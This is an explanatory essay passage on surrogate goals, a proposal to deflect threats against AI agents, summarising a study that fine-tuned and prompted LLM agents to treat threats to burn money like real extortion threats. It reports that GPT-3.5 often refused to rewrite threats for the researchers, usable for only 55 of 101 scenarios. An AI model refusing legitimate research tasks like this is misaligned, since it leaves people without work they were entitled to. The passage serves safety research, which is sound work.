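Surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, avoid this by making the harmless threat exactly as expensive and as effective as the harmful one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent run part of his business. Alice threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care just as much about Alice burning 100 dollars of her own money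 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

Alice doesn't lose by the surrogate goal, so she has no reason to resist it, as she might if the agent refused to give in to any threat. But she doesn't gain either, so she might keep threatening the business. Bob could give her a reason to switch to threats to burn money by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats about advertisements. If she didn't know about the surrogate goal, this would only make his agent more stubborn in the face of real harm. She also has to believe that the agent really minds about burnt money.

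Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give this goal to agents based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, models from 2022 to 2024. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with three versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. In the first version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about him, and in the second, to burn the money that spreading them would have cost. The third version was always a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, which the agent was supposed to ignore. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, until the researchers told them not to.

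They compared four methods.

- Instructions in the prompt that explained the surrogate goal. This worked much less well than the others.
- Fine-tuning on examples, which they tried only with GPT-3.5. This came closest to making the model treat burnt money like a real threat.
- Three separate steps. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the corresponding real threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version. This did almost as well as fine-tuning.
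- The same three steps, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting. This worked about as well as the ordinary version.

In the three-step methods, the model that makes the final decision never learns that the threat was only to burn money. If it knew that nobody would get hurt, it might be less inclined to give in, and the surrogate goal would lose its effect. This small, temporary ignorance is much easier to arrange than ignorance of what people dread, because the designers control everything the model reads in the final step.

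Using three steps also caused the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where the agent could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat, its behaviour changed by about 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent after fine-tuning. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, and gave usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The experiment shows that an agent can respond to the two threats alike, but it does not show that real extortionists would switch to the harmless one. The agents also had only two options, to give in or to refuse. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with friendly ones, but it has no obvious equivalent response to somebody burning money.

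Surrogate goals also don't solve the problem of sign errors, because deflecting threats and guarding against sign errors call for different weights. Bob's agent assigns burnt money exactly as much disvalue as attacks on his business, so a version with the sign reversed would value both equally. To guard against a sign error, a decoy has to outweigh everything people dread, but any extra weight makes threats against it more effective. A very small margin might satisfy both requirements, but to set it, designers would have to study the worst outcomes in detail to learn how much disvalue an AI could produce with a given amount of resources.
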